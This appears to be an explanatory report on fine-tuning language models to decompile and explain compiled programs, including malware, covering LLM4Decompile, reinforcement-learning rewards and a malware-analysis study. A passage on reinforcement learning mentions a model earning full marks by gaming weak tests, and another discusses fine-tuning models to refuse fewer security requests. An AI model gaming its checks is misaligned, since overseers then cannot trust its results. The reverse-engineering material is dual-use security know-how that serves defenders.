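# Fine-Tuning AI Models for Security Work on Compiled Programs

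## Compiled programs, reverse engineering and fine-tuning

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does, and how, from the compiled program alone. Programmers write source code in languages such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. Buyers of commercial software and victims of malware usually have only the resulting file, called a binary. AI developers now train language models further to do part of the reverse engineering. These models range from LLM4Decompile, a family of small open models that turn machine code back into C, to the Cyber models that OpenAI introduced between April and December 2026.

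### What a compiler discards

A compiler discards much of the information that helps people read a program, because the processor doesn't need it. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that binaries often lack variable names, function names, comments and much of the information about types (whether four bytes in memory hold a whole number, a fraction or part of an address). The compiler also turns loops and if-statements into jumps between instructions, and a record's named fields into memory accesses at certain distances from a starting address.

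A short C function shows most of this. It adds up the whole numbers in an array, a row of values that sit one after another in memory:

```c
int sum_array(int *values, int count) {
    int total = 0;               /* running total */
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += values[i];
    return total;
}
```

On the common x86-64 processors the function receives the array's address in a register (a small storage slot inside the processor) named rdi and the number of elements in another, esi. It returns its result in eax. Dive into Systems' *Arrays*, a page of an online textbook, gives assembly for this function that has the marks of a compiler working without optimisation. In Intel's notation, with labels added for legibility, it runs:

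```
        push  rbp
        mov   rbp, rsp
        mov   [rbp-24], rdi        ; address of the array
        mov   [rbp-28], esi        ; number of elements
        mov   dword [rbp-4], 0     ; total
        mov   dword [rbp-8], 0     ; i
        jmp   check
again:  mov   eax, [rbp-8]
        cdqe                       ; widen i to 64 bits
        lea   rdx, [rax*4]         ; each element takes 4 bytes
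        mov   rax, [rbp-24]
        add   rax, rdx
        mov   eax, [rax]           ; fetch the element
        add   [rbp-4], eax
        add   dword [rbp-8], 1
check:  mov   eax, [rbp-8]
        cmp   eax, [rbp-28]
        jl    again                ; repeat while i < count
        mov   eax, [rbp-4]
        pop   rbp
        ret
```

Without optimisation, every variable has its own place in memory, and every statement fetches its variables afresh. This is inefficient but deliberate. According to *Optimization Levels*, in the manual for the widely used compiler GCC, the aim is to compile quickly and produce a program that behaves under a debugger as the source would lead one to expect. A patient reader can still recognise the original C in the compiled code, though nothing shows that the four bytes at rbp-4 were once named "total".

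With light optimisation (the setting -O1) the loop shrinks from eleven instructions per element to four. This listing follows one in UT Austin's *Assignment 2* (2026), a programming exercise:

```
        test  esi, esi
        jle   empty                ; no elements to add
        mov   rax, rdi             ; current position
        lea   edx, [rsi-1]
        lea   rcx, [rdi+rdx*4+4]   ; first address past the array
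        mov   edx, 0               ; total
again:  add   edx, [rax]
        add   rax, 4
        cmp   rax, rcx
        jne   again
done:   mov   eax, edx
        ret
empty:  mov   edx, 0
        jmp   done
```

The compiled code replaces the counter i with an address that moves four bytes at a time until it reaches the end of the array. Translating these lines back into C one by one would produce a loop over a moving pointer, with a separate check for an empty array. That program would be correct, but it would differ from the one the programmer wrote. GCC's *Debugging Options* page warns that some declared variables may not exist at all in optimised code. At the more aggressive setting -O3, as UT Austin explains, the compiler loads four elements at once into a 128-bit register and keeps four running subtotals, although the C source does not group elements in fours. It adds the subtotals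 together after the loop and handles any leftover elements in separate code.

Some of the missing information can be inferred from the assembly. The four-byte step shows the width of an element, and the instruction jle is used for comparisons of signed numbers, so the count was probably a signed integer. Whether the elements themselves were signed cannot be recovered, because the processor adds signed and unsigned 32-bit numbers with the same instruction. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes compilation as many-to-one because different sources can produce the same binary. *DIRE* (2019), a paper on restoring lost variable names, gives an example of two differently written C loops that compile to identical assembly.

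A compiler can optionally add debugging information that preserves names and types, but commercial vendors rarely ship it, and malware authors have good reason to leave it out. Many vendors and malware authors also strip the binary, which removes the remaining function and variable names.

### Disassemblers, decompilers and debuggers

A disassembler reverses the last and most mechanical step of compilation by turning machine code back into assembly. The result looks much like the listings above, but without labels. According to the notes for Harvard's CS 61 course, labels disappear when assembly is converted to executable instructions, so the jumps in a disassembled program refer to addresses instead of names.

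A decompiler tries to recover something like C from a compiled program. According to Kohli and colleagues, it first disassembles the code and converts it into an intermediate form that is easier to analyze. It then traces how data and control move through the program, and finally applies rules of thumb to propose loops and types. The output can be hard to read at first. The security researcher Edward Schwartz ran Ghidra, a free decompiler, on a function from ls, the Unix command that lists files. Ghidra named the function FUN_0010b1b0 and its inputs param_1 and param_2, both addresses of eight-byte values of "undefined" type. But the function calls a library routine to find the last full stop in each of two strings, then calls a routine that compares strings. From these calls, an analyst can infer that it compares file names by their extensions. The names of the library routines survive because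 the program needs them to locate those routines when it starts.

Lost structure causes more trouble than lost names when someone wants to change the program. *SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) shows a function that fills in a single record, which the Hex-Rays decompiler presented as seven unrelated character arrays. A human reader can tolerate this, but a compiler recompiling the code may place the arrays in a different order in memory, and the new program then reads the wrong bytes.

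*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) notes that conventional decompilers show where their analysis is unresolved, using placeholder types such as undefined4 when they cannot determine the real one. A language model that rewrites the same function tends to supply a plausible type and a sensible name, whether or not the binary supports them. Kohli and colleagues warn that models can hallucinate code that looks flawless but subtly changes what the program does. Learning from examples still has the most to offer in recovering names, because rules have so little left to work with. Of the 394 primary studies that Shimane and colleagues classified, 277 use classical techniques and 117 use machine learning, mostly to recover names, polish decompiler output and translate whole functions.

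A debugger works on a program while it runs. Ubuntu's manual page for GDB, a standard debugger, lists four uses: starting a program under chosen conditions, stopping it at a chosen point, examining its state there, and changing something to see what follows. In the optimised loop above, GDB would show the value in edx growing with each pass, making it clear that the register holds the running total.

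Analysts can read a program without running it (static analysis) or watch it as it runs (dynamic analysis). In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) had 16 reverse engineers recreate a recent piece of work while an interviewer watched and asked questions. The engineers first got an overview of the program and then scanned the parts that looked promising, mostly using static analysis for both steps. They used dynamic analysis last, to test specific hypotheses. For example, an engineer who spots a routine that copies text without checking its length might suspect an overflow, and would then check whether unlimited user input can reach it. This order makes sense because an engineer needs a hypothesis before testing it, but a study of 16 people cannot show how common each habit is.

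Static analysis can reach code that rarely runs, but it works poorly on obfuscated programs, which have been altered to be hard to follow without changing what they do. Dynamic analysis shows only the paths the program took, and the program may behave differently when observed. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on unfamiliar binaries, includes protections against both methods. Some scramble the order of execution so that the program no longer decompiles into readable code, some keep text and code encrypted until they are needed, and some detect a debugger.

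### What the work is for

Reverse engineering is slow. Participants in a study by Votipka and colleagues demonstrated programs that had taken them from several hours to weeks to reverse engineer. In an earlier experiment cited in the same paper, people took an average of 39 minutes to answer common malware questions about snippets of fewer than 150 lines. Vals AI puts the number of new malicious samples at about 732,000 a day. No team of analysts can read them all, so the first step is triage, a quick sort to pick out the few samples worth an expert's time.

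Closed-source products are another large area for security work on compiled programs. By Vals AI's count, 46.5% of the 1,635 vulnerabilities in a catalogue of those that attackers have exploited come from vendors that do not release source code. A customer who wants to check such a product independently has only the binary. The same is true of firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras. *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) cites a scan of 16 million home networks that found at least one vulnerable smart device in 40% of households worldwide.

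Defenders also have to harden programs whose source code they cannot get. A vendor may withhold the source or go out of business, and owners sometimes lose it themselves. DARPA's *Assured Micropatching*, a page on a US defence research programme, mentions lost source versions and undocumented build processes. With only the binary, defenders can still look for flaws by reading it or, with less effort, by recognising an old copy of a public library with known vulnerabilities. They can patch the binary by overwriting faulty instructions or redirecting the program to corrected ones. If patching is impractical, they can work around the flaw by switching off the vulnerable component, blocking its network access, or turning on operating system protections.

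Equation Editor, a component of Microsoft Office dating from 2000, received several of these treatments at once. In 2017 the security firm Embedi reported that an overlong font name could overrun the memory set aside for it and let an attacker run code. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Office Equation Editor stack buffer overflow* (2017) gave instructions for disabling the component and for forcing the system to load it at an unpredictable address, which defeated the known attack. Microsoft issued a corrected file. Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, compared it with the old one and found every matched function at the same address, although the code of five had changed. A compiler would hardly produce that, so somebody must have edited the machine code by hand. The edit added a length check to one function while making it 14 bytes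 shorter. A popular explanation is that Microsoft had lost the source code, but its actual reason is unknown.

Researchers have since automated much of this work. Jänich and colleagues compile the corrected version of a public library, match it against the copy in a device's firmware, and replace only the blocks of instructions that differ. Their prototype fixed 76% of the targeted vulnerabilities in a standard benchmark and 96% in a set of real firmware images, but the method works only if someone has already published a fix. Dai and colleagues' system, SCRIBE, decompiles the faulty function to C, lets a person or a model correct it, and recompiles it with the original memory layout preserved. It handled 13 of 14 real vulnerabilities. In a trial with 18 people, every attempted patch succeeded with SCRIBE, compared with 3.7% without it. Three general models, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini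 2.5 Pro, went from 0% to 100% with SCRIBE and no further training.

All of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both protection and attack. Suppose someone extracts the firmware of a home router, finds an outdated library in it, and works out how data from the network reaches the faulty function. An engineer at the manufacturer would then write a fix, while an intruder would write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the router do something it should not allow. Up to that point, both have read the same instructions for the same purpose, and might well have asked a model the same questions. Jänich and colleagues remark that the lax security of cheap devices makes their patches feasible as well as necessary, because many update mechanisms accept altered firmware, but those mechanisms will accept an intruder's firmware too.

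### How fine-tuning works

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how probable it makes each possible next piece of text. General training sets these weights using a very large amount of prose and code. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and continues training on narrower material. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, among the methods for adapting general models to particular tasks.

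In supervised fine-tuning the model receives an input x together with the desired answer y, cut into pieces y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each correct next piece a high probability. Decompilation suits this method because examples cost almost nothing: compile some open-source C, and the assembly is x and the source is y. Kohli and colleagues describe one collection with two million such pairs. The weakness lies in the loss, which measures closeness to the original text and takes no account of behaviour. Write "<=" for "<" in the summing loop and the text has barely changed, but the program now reads past the end of the array.

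LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the same training affordable. Most weights sit in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small.

When d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the almost 16.8 million in W. A small team can therefore adapt a model on modest hardware and store the result as a small add-on file. However, this method limits how far each matrix can change.

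Reinforcement learning uses a check instead of a reference answer. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Formally, training increases the expected reward E[R(x, y)] over the model's own answers y to a task x. Security work offers many possible checks, such as whether a decompiled function compiles and passes the original's tests, or whether an input crashes a program. The quality of the training depends on the quality of the check, because a weak check can reward wrong answers. If every test of the summing function used an array with one element, a model could get full marks with "return values[0]".

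A model can also produce better results without extra training. Of the 18 decompilation methods that Kohli and colleagues review, nine fine-tune an existing model, eight use an existing model unchanged, and one pre-trains a model for decompilation. Agent4Decompile, which did best in their tests at recovering code that compiles and behaves correctly, uses an unchanged model and lets it repair its drafts with feedback from a compiler and test runs. Any claim that a fine-tuned model performs better therefore needs a comparison with a good general model that has good tools.

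That comparison has a complication of its own. Developers train general models to refuse some requests, and because reverse engineering is dual-use, legitimate questions about flaws in a binary can fall on the wrong side of the line. Fine-tuning can give a model new skill, or it can make the model refuse less often; OpenAI calls models with the second kind of training "cyber-permissive". A test score mixes the two:

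P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Fine-tuning can raise a model's test score by reducing refusals, even if the model learns no reverse engineering. Suppose a base model refuses 40% of the tasks in a test and solves half of the rest, for a score of 30%. A variant that refuses nothing and solves half of all the tasks would score 50%. To measure skill alone, testers have to compare the models on tasks that both attempt, or count refusals separately from failures. Risk can rise whether a model gains skill or only refuses less, because refusals keep most users from using the skills it already has.

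## LLM4Decompile: training a model to turn machine code back into source code

Decompilation is a good test of whether fine-tuning adds skill, because a model has little reason to refuse to decompile a textbook function. Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained LLM4Decompile, a family of small open models, to turn machine code for x86 processors back into C. They started from DeepSeek-Coder, a general programming model. Before this training, the version with 6.7 billion weights reconstructed none of the test functions correctly from assembly. Afterward, it succeeded 45% of the time. Newer general models have overtaken LLM4Decompile, but the paper remains the clearest published account of how developers add such a skill.

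### Making the training pairs

The training data came from ExeBench, a public collection of five million C functions. Tan and colleagues compiled the functions with GCC at four optimisation levels, from O0 (none) to O3 (aggressive), disassembled the results, and paired each listing with its source. The summing function in the background section, for example, would appear as both an unoptimised listing and an O1 listing, each paired with the same C code. This multiplies the data and exposes the model to very different instructions that come from the same program. The researchers also removed near-duplicates and samples shorter than ten tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

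The models trained on two sets of pairs. The first had 7.2 million pairs from functions that had been compiled but not linked into a complete program, so calls to other functions had only placeholder addresses. The models then trained on 1.6 million pairs from complete executables.

Tan and colleagues used two tests to check what each training set contributed. HumanEval-Decompile consists of 164 short programming exercises that they translated from Python into C and that need only the standard C library. ExeBench uses functions from real projects on GitHub, and many of these functions rely on types and functions defined elsewhere in the project. A 6.7-billion-weight model trained only on unlinked code solved 37.5% of the exercises but 6.8% of the real-world functions. With executables alone, the figures were 23.8% and 26.7%. Training on both in sequence raised the score on the exercises to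 45.4%, but the score on real-world functions was 18.0%, lower than with executables alone. How well these models learned to decompile each kind of code depended heavily on how closely the training examples resembled the test.

### The loss function

Each training example is a single sequence of tokens. It begins with a line announcing assembly code, followed by the listing, a line asking for the source, and finally the source itself. If the source occupies positions i to j, the loss for supervised fine-tuning from the background section becomes

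L(θ) = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = i, …, j.

As before, θ stands for the model's weights. The correct token at position t is xₜ, and P is the probability the model assigns to it, given all earlier tokens, including the assembly. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Because the sum starts at i, the loss excludes the model's predictions of the assembly.

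When the source for the summing function so far reads "for (int i = 0; i", the next token should be "<". The evidence is the jl instruction at the end of the unoptimised listing, which repeats the loop as long as i is less than the count. Training on many examples strengthens the connection between jl and "<". Nothing in the assembly indicates the variable name "total", so the model can only learn which names are common in functions of this kind. Predicting "sum" instead raises the loss, even though the program would behave identically.

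### Translating assembly or repairing Ghidra's output

Tan and colleagues built two kinds of model. The End models (for "end to end") translate assembly directly, while the Ref models (for "refine") rewrite Ghidra's C-like output. Both use the same target and loss function. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this kind of rewriting as a separate task that aims to produce cleaner code that compiles again and keeps the program's behaviour.

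Take the summing function compiled at O1. An End model receives the assembly from the background section. To recover a loop over i, it has to connect several instructions: one that calculates the address just past the array, one that moves the current position by four bytes, and a comparison between the two addresses. A Ref model starts from something like this, written here in Ghidra's style as an illustration:

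```c
int FUN_00101139(int *param_1, int param_2)
{
  int *piVar1;
  int iVar2;

  if (param_2 < 1) {
    return 0;
  }
  piVar1 = param_1 + (ulong)(param_2 - 1) + 1;
  iVar2 = 0;
  do {
    iVar2 = iVar2 + *param_1;
    param_1 = param_1 + 1;
  } while (param_1 != piVar1);
  return iVar2;
}
```

Ghidra has already turned registers into variables and jumps into a loop, and it has recognised a step of four bytes as a step of one array element. The Ref model still has to see that a do-while loop behind a check for an empty array amounts to an ordinary for-loop, replace the moving pointer with an index, and choose names. A good answer from either model would be:

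```c
int func0(int *a, int n) {
    int i, sum = 0;
    for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += a[i];
    return sum;
}
```

The paper's own example is a slightly harder function, which checks whether any two numbers in an array are closer together than a given threshold. Working from assembly, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, wrongly treated the array as two-dimensional. Ghidra preserved the logic but made the threshold the first input instead of the third, and referred to a constant only by its address. When GPT-4o cleaned up Ghidra's version, most of the awkward address arithmetic remained. The End and Ref models each returned two nested for-loops that matched the original except for the names.

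Repairing Ghidra's output worked better overall. The 6.7-billion-weight Ref model, trained on 2 billion tokens, averaged 52.7% on the exercises, while its End counterpart, trained on 15 billion, averaged 45.4%. Ghidra supplies analysis that the End model has to learn from examples. But a Ref model also inherits Ghidra's mistakes, and it has little chance of detecting them without the assembly.

### Scores by optimisation level

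These percentages measure re-executability, the share of decompiled functions that compile again and pass the original's tests. For N functions it can be written

R = (1/N) Σₖ [dₖ compiles, and dₖ(x) = sₖ(x) for every x in Tₖ],

where sₖ is an original function, dₖ its decompiled version and Tₖ a set of test inputs. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Decompile-Bench*, point out that true equivalence would require the same output for every possible input. A finite set of tests only approximates this.

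On HumanEval-Decompile, Tan and colleagues reported these rates, in per cent:

| Input | System | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, before training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Assembly | GPT-4o | 30.5 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| Assembly | LLM4Decompile-End-6.7B | 68.1 | 39.5 | 36.7 | 37.2 | 45.4 |
| Binary | Ghidra alone | 34.8 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 20.1 |
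| Ghidra's output | GPT-4o | 47.0 | 34.2 | 28.7 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| Ghidra's output | LLM4Decompile-Ref-6.7B | 74.4 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 42.1 | 52.7 |

The starting model mattered too. When the researchers applied the same Ref training to Yi-Coder, a newer general programming model with 9 billion weights, the average rose to 64.9%. Better general coding ability evidently carries over to decompilation, which was an early hint that general models might catch up with specialized ones.

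Most of the decline with optimisation happens between O0 and O1, where the End model drops from 68% to 40%. It loses only a couple more points by O3. The two listings of the summing function suggest why. A model can translate the unoptimised listing almost statement by statement. At O1 the counter i is gone, so a model trained to reproduce the source must add one with the right starting value and limit. Higher levels rearrange the code further and often lengthen it, and Tan and colleagues found that success also fell as the input grew longer, though less for the larger model. Full-sized programs add the problem of inlining, where the compiler copies one function's body into another, so a single function in the binary may contain pieces of several source functions.

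### What re-executability rewards

A decompiled function can fail this test even when its logic is correct. One ExeBench function stores a new state in the record for a hardware device. GPT-4o decompiled it into a function that writes a number to an address, which is what the machine code does. But the test required the project's own types, whose names do not survive compilation, so the output failed.

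Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) noticed in *Decaf* that Ghidra's output often fails to compile because it uses functions, types and global variables without declaring them. They wrote an exporter that adds the missing declarations from Ghidra's internal databases. On stripped ExeBench functions compiled at O2, this raised Ghidra's score from 34.2% to 80.3% without changing its analysis of the code. The largest LLM4Decompile model available to them, with 22 billion weights, scored 24.0% on the same functions. Ghidra's 20% in the 2024 comparison probably reflects the same problem, at least in part, since its version of the threshold function uses the type "undefined4", which no C compiler recognises. Some of the fine-tuned models' lead over Ghidra in 2024 may therefore have come from writing complete C.

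The same experiments support the explanation for the effect of optimisation. With its declarations restored, Ghidra's score fell only slightly, from 83.1% on unoptimised code to 80.3% at O2. Ghidra can write out an optimised loop as it stands. The language models had learned to imitate the original source, and their scores fell more.

Shypula and colleagues also give an example of the opposite failure, readable code that is wrong. The original function splits a number into two factors. LLM4Decompile produced a short, clear loop but left out the check that the factors multiply to that number, so for 7 its version returns 3 and 2 instead of 7 and 1. Ghidra's version was correct, but it was full of names like iVar2 and had a jump to a label, so an analyst in a hurry would probably prefer LLM4Decompile's.

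However, correct behaviour is not enough for every purpose. In another test, the researchers took 296 small functions, half of them with a deliberate flaw. CodeQL, a program that scans source code for known kinds of vulnerability, had classified all of them correctly from the original source. The researchers compiled and decompiled the functions, then ran CodeQL again. It found less than 1% of the flaws in Ghidra's output, even with the improved exporter, and 14.3% in the output of one version of their fine-tuned decompiler. Fine-tuning helps produce code that resembles what programmers write, which is easier for other tools to analyse.

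### The test on obfuscated code

A tool that recovers source code can also help people copy software without the right to do so. Tan and colleagues therefore tested their models on binaries protected with two standard forms of obfuscation. Control flow flattening cuts a function into blocks and places them side by side inside a loop, where a switch statement chooses which block runs next. Bogus control flow adds meaningless instructions and extra blocks with conditions that are hard to evaluate in advance.

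Flattening cut the Ref model's average from 52.7% to 5.2%, and bogus control flow cut it to 11.6%. Ghidra alone scored 7.9% and 4.4% respectively. The researchers concluded that ordinary obfuscation already protects software against unauthorised decompilation with their models, and that vendors usually combine several such methods before release.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because its models had trained on normally compiled code and had one attempt at each function, without a debugger or any other tool. The procedure that produced the training pairs could also produce pairs with obfuscated code, so the weakness may come as much from the training data as from the method. The test also required a complete working copy of each function, but someone looking for a vulnerability may need to understand only a small part of it. Malware authors routinely use obfuscation, whereas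 plenty of software that matters for security has little or none. A decompiler's failure on obfuscated code may therefore hinder defenders more than it hinders people searching commercial products for flaws.

Later papers from the same group nevertheless repeated the reassurance in stronger terms. The ethics statement in *Decompile-Bench* says that obfuscation makes effective decompilation "impossible", and Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SK2Decompile*, call it "infeasible". Both refer to the 2024 experiment. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, are more cautious and describe their system's effectiveness on obfuscated and otherwise protected binaries as unexplored. Agents that can run tools and try repeatedly are a separate case, which SRE Bench tests directly on protected programs.

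### Better training data, and malware

LLM4Decompile was trained on ExeBench, where many of the types and declarations surrounding the functions are synthetic stand-ins. Tan and colleagues built Decompile-Bench from real software. They compiled 3,961 C and C++ projects from GitHub and extracted about 100 million binary functions, although the projects contained only about 5 million source functions.

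Inlining and optimisation made it difficult to match binary functions to source functions. Debugging information links instructions to lines of source, but the lines for one binary function may come from several source functions and appear out of order. The researchers collected every source function that contained any of these lines and chose the one with the largest overlap. They then filtered out pairs from system or library headers (about 45%, mostly trivial), duplicates within the same binary (20%) and near-duplicates across binaries (another 32%), which left two million pairs.

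Further training on a tenth of these raised the smallest End model from 16.2% to 20.9% on HumanEval and from 20.5% to 24.9% on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. The filtering was essential. The same number of unfiltered pairs lowered both scores slightly, and more data from ExeBench made almost no difference. Still, the commercial decompiler IDA Pro, with no language model at all, reached 18.2% and 24.5% in the same comparison. (These figures are lower than those in the 2024 paper, where the same End model scored 27.3% on HumanEval. The test sets differ, so scores are comparable only within one paper.)

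*ReF Decompile* (2025) gives the model information that a single function's assembly leaves out. It first rewrites the disassembled code with labels to make jumps easier to follow. If the function uses data stored elsewhere in the binary, the model can request it by giving the label and the expected type. In LLM4Decompile's threshold example, the model could look up the constant that Ghidra could only name by its address, while an End model has to guess the value from context.

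Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted models to malware in *LLM4CodeRE*. They argue that ordinary training code contains too little of the obfuscation and anti-debugging tricks found in malware. They first trained their model to predict the next token in disassembled and decompiled malware, then fine-tuned it with LoRA to translate assembly to source and source to assembly. One version has a separate add-on for each direction, and the other uses a short prefix to specify the direction.

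The version with the prefix reached a re-executability of 86%, against 48% for LLM4Decompile. But Jelodar and colleagues use a weaker definition of the term. The code only has to compile and run within time and memory limits, so a program that does nothing would pass. The reference source is also uncertain, because the original source of malware is rarely available. The researchers used Ghidra's output as the correct answer instead, so a model trained this way learns partly to imitate Ghidra. The version with separate add-ons came closer to these references in wording, but only 53% of its programs ran. The experiment shows that training on malware brings a model's output closer to decompiled malware, but not whether that output describes the malware's behaviour more accurately.

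### Reinforcement learning

The loss function in LLM4Decompile treats every token alike. As Tan and colleagues note in *SK2Decompile*, a misplaced semicolon that stops a program from compiling may cost no more than a harmless change of name. They split decompilation between two models. One recovers the structure, with placeholders such as var1 for all lost names, and the other replaces the placeholders with meaningful names. After ordinary fine-tuning, the structure model went through reinforcement learning with the reward

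r = 0 if the code does not compile, and r = 1 + |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S| if it does.

G is the set of placeholders in the generated code, and S is the set in the correct version. The fraction is 1 when the sets match and 0 when they have nothing in common. The naming model received a reward for code close in meaning to the original, so using "sum" in place of "total" no longer counts as an outright error.

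Ordinary fine-tuning of the 6.7-billion-weight LLM4Decompile as a single model on the new data gave 54.9% on HumanEval. Splitting the task raised this to 63.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 69.0%. The reward doesn't measure whether the code behaves correctly, because writing tests for real-world programs would have taken too many resources. A reward for compiling still increased the share of outputs that passed HumanEval's tests.

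AutoDecompiler, which Liu and colleagues released in 2026, does run the code. The main part of its reward is −1 if the code fails to compile, −0.6 if it crashes or runs too long, −0.3 if it gives a wrong output and 1 if it passes every test. Smaller parts reward valid C and structure and data flow similar to the original's. The model gets up to three attempts, and training penalises revisions that make the answer worse. In one example, the correct output for the input 3 was 3, 5, 7, but the first attempt produced 3, 7, 9. The model corrected the formula after receiving the failed test.

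To isolate the effect of training, Liu and colleagues gave every version of the model the same three attempts, starting from the output of IDA Pro. On HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion weights scored 55.0% without special training, 72.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 94.1% after reinforcement learning. LLM4Decompile had reported a score of zero for a DeepSeek-Coder model of that size. The model scored 55.0% here because it started from a decompiler's draft instead of assembly and received feedback from tests.

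The jump to 94.1% on HumanEval calls for some caution, because reinforcement learning added only 2.5 points on MBPP, from 62.2% to 64.8%. The researchers had chosen how to weight the parts of the reward by experimenting on HumanEval, which may have favoured that test. The HumanEval score also fell to 65.3% when they compiled the functions with Clang instead of GCC, and to 50.6% when they replaced IDA Pro with Ghidra.

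Feedback can improve a decompiler's output without further training the decompiler. Shypula and colleagues had the 22-billion-weight LLM4Decompile write 32 versions of each function, compiled them all, and used another model to choose the one whose instructions best matched the original binary. This raised its score on stripped O2 code from 24.0% to 73.5%. A simpler method, choosing the version with the most similar bytes, gave 71.2%. Both methods work best when the analyst knows, or can infer, which compiler and settings produced the binary.

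### General models catch up

In 2024, fine-tuning gave LLM4Decompile a clear lead over GPT-4o. By September 2025 the order had reversed: in the *SK2Decompile* experiments, GPT-5-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, scored 56.8% on HumanEval and LLM4Decompile 41.7%. Liu and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, here with average re-executability in per cent:

| Input | System | Special training | HumanEval | MBPP |
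|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | GPT-5.6 | no | 60.1 | 55.8 |
| Assembly | GPT-5.6 with the Codex agent | no | 66.3 | 51.9 |
| Assembly | LLM4Decompile-6.7B, with Decompile-Bench data | yes | 39.5 | 43.7 |
| Assembly | CIM-6.7B | yes | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| Assembly | AutoDecompiler-6.7B | yes | 79.3 | 66.4 |
| IDA Pro's output | DeepSeek-V4 | no | 72.0 | 60.7 |
| IDA Pro's output | DeepSeek-V4 with its coding agent | no | 93.8 | 60.9 |
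| IDA Pro's output | DeepSeek-V4 with DecLLM | no | 83.5 | 67.4 |
| IDA Pro's output | SK2Decompile-6.7B | yes | 69.0 | 59.6 |
| IDA Pro's output | AutoDecompiler-6.7B | yes | 94.1 | 64.8 |

CIM is an earlier specialist model from Liu's group, and DecLLM is a procedure that feeds compiler errors and failed runs back to an unchanged general model. GPT-5.6 easily beats the LLM4Decompile model and roughly equals CIM. DeepSeek-V4 does slightly better than SK2Decompile on both tests. AutoDecompiler keeps a substantial lead when the input is assembly, but it had test feedback and up to three attempts. When DeepSeek-V4 is given IDA Pro's output and uses DecLLM to check its work, AutoDecompiler's lead almost disappears on HumanEval, and DeepSeek-V4 is ahead on MBPP.

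The comparison may understate general models, because it used the "luna" version of GPT-5.6 and the "flash" version of DeepSeek-V4, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. General models also seem to depend less on a particular set of tools. With Ghidra's output instead of IDA Pro's, DeepSeek-V4 scored higher on HumanEval (54.0%) than the 6.7-billion-weight AutoDecompiler (50.6%), although the 30-billion-weight version still led (64.1%).

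Small specialised models are still cheap to run in large numbers, and an organisation can keep them on its own machines, which matters when a binary is confidential. But all these tests use single functions, most of them short. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AutoDecompiler makes little use of the connections between functions, such as calls and shared data. An analyst needs those connections to trace how network data reaches a faulty function.

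## REx86 and human analysts: does a model help people understand malware?

Researchers can score a decompiler by running its output, but to learn whether a model helps people understand malware, they have to watch people work. In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models to explain x86 assembly, then gave the best model's comments to students analysing a malware sample. These students worked out the sample's purpose more often than students given the unmodified model's comments, but the groups were so small that chance could easily explain the difference.

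### Why the model runs locally

Some analysts work in classified facilities or industrial plants whose networks have no outside connection, so they cannot use a cloud model. Even where a connection exists, Lea and colleagues call sending malware to an outside provider "reckless", because the code could escape or run by accident. A binary may also contain confidential data. REx86 runs at full precision on one high-end gaming graphics card and produces over 100 tokens a second. The researchers wanted a useful model for closed networks and did not try to beat the best cloud models.

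### The assembly dataset and the eight models

The training set has 5,981 entries. Almost half (2,877) are questions and answers that GPT-4o wrote from x86 manuals and textbooks. Another 2,560 pair a snippet of code with a statement of its purpose. These come from a collection of shellcode, the short pieces of machine code that attackers run by exploiting a vulnerability. Another 221 train the model to fill in missing lines. Only 323 train it to write comments, although the students later received mainly comments.

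People wrote most of this assembly by hand, so it differs from what a disassembler produces from compiled C. Lea and colleagues looked for commented disassembly and found very little, and they name this scarcity as a main limit on the model.

They tuned eight models with LoRA, trying six settings for each, and measured the results in two ways. One was the loss on held-out examples. The other was cosine similarity. For this, a separate model turns the generated answer and the reference answer into lists of numbers, A and B, that represent their meaning, and the score is

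cos(A, B) = A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Similarity before | Similarity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.396 | 0.491 | +24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.556 | 0.669 | +20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.565 | 0.470 | −16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.490 | 0.552 | +12.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.513 | 0.692 | +34.7% |
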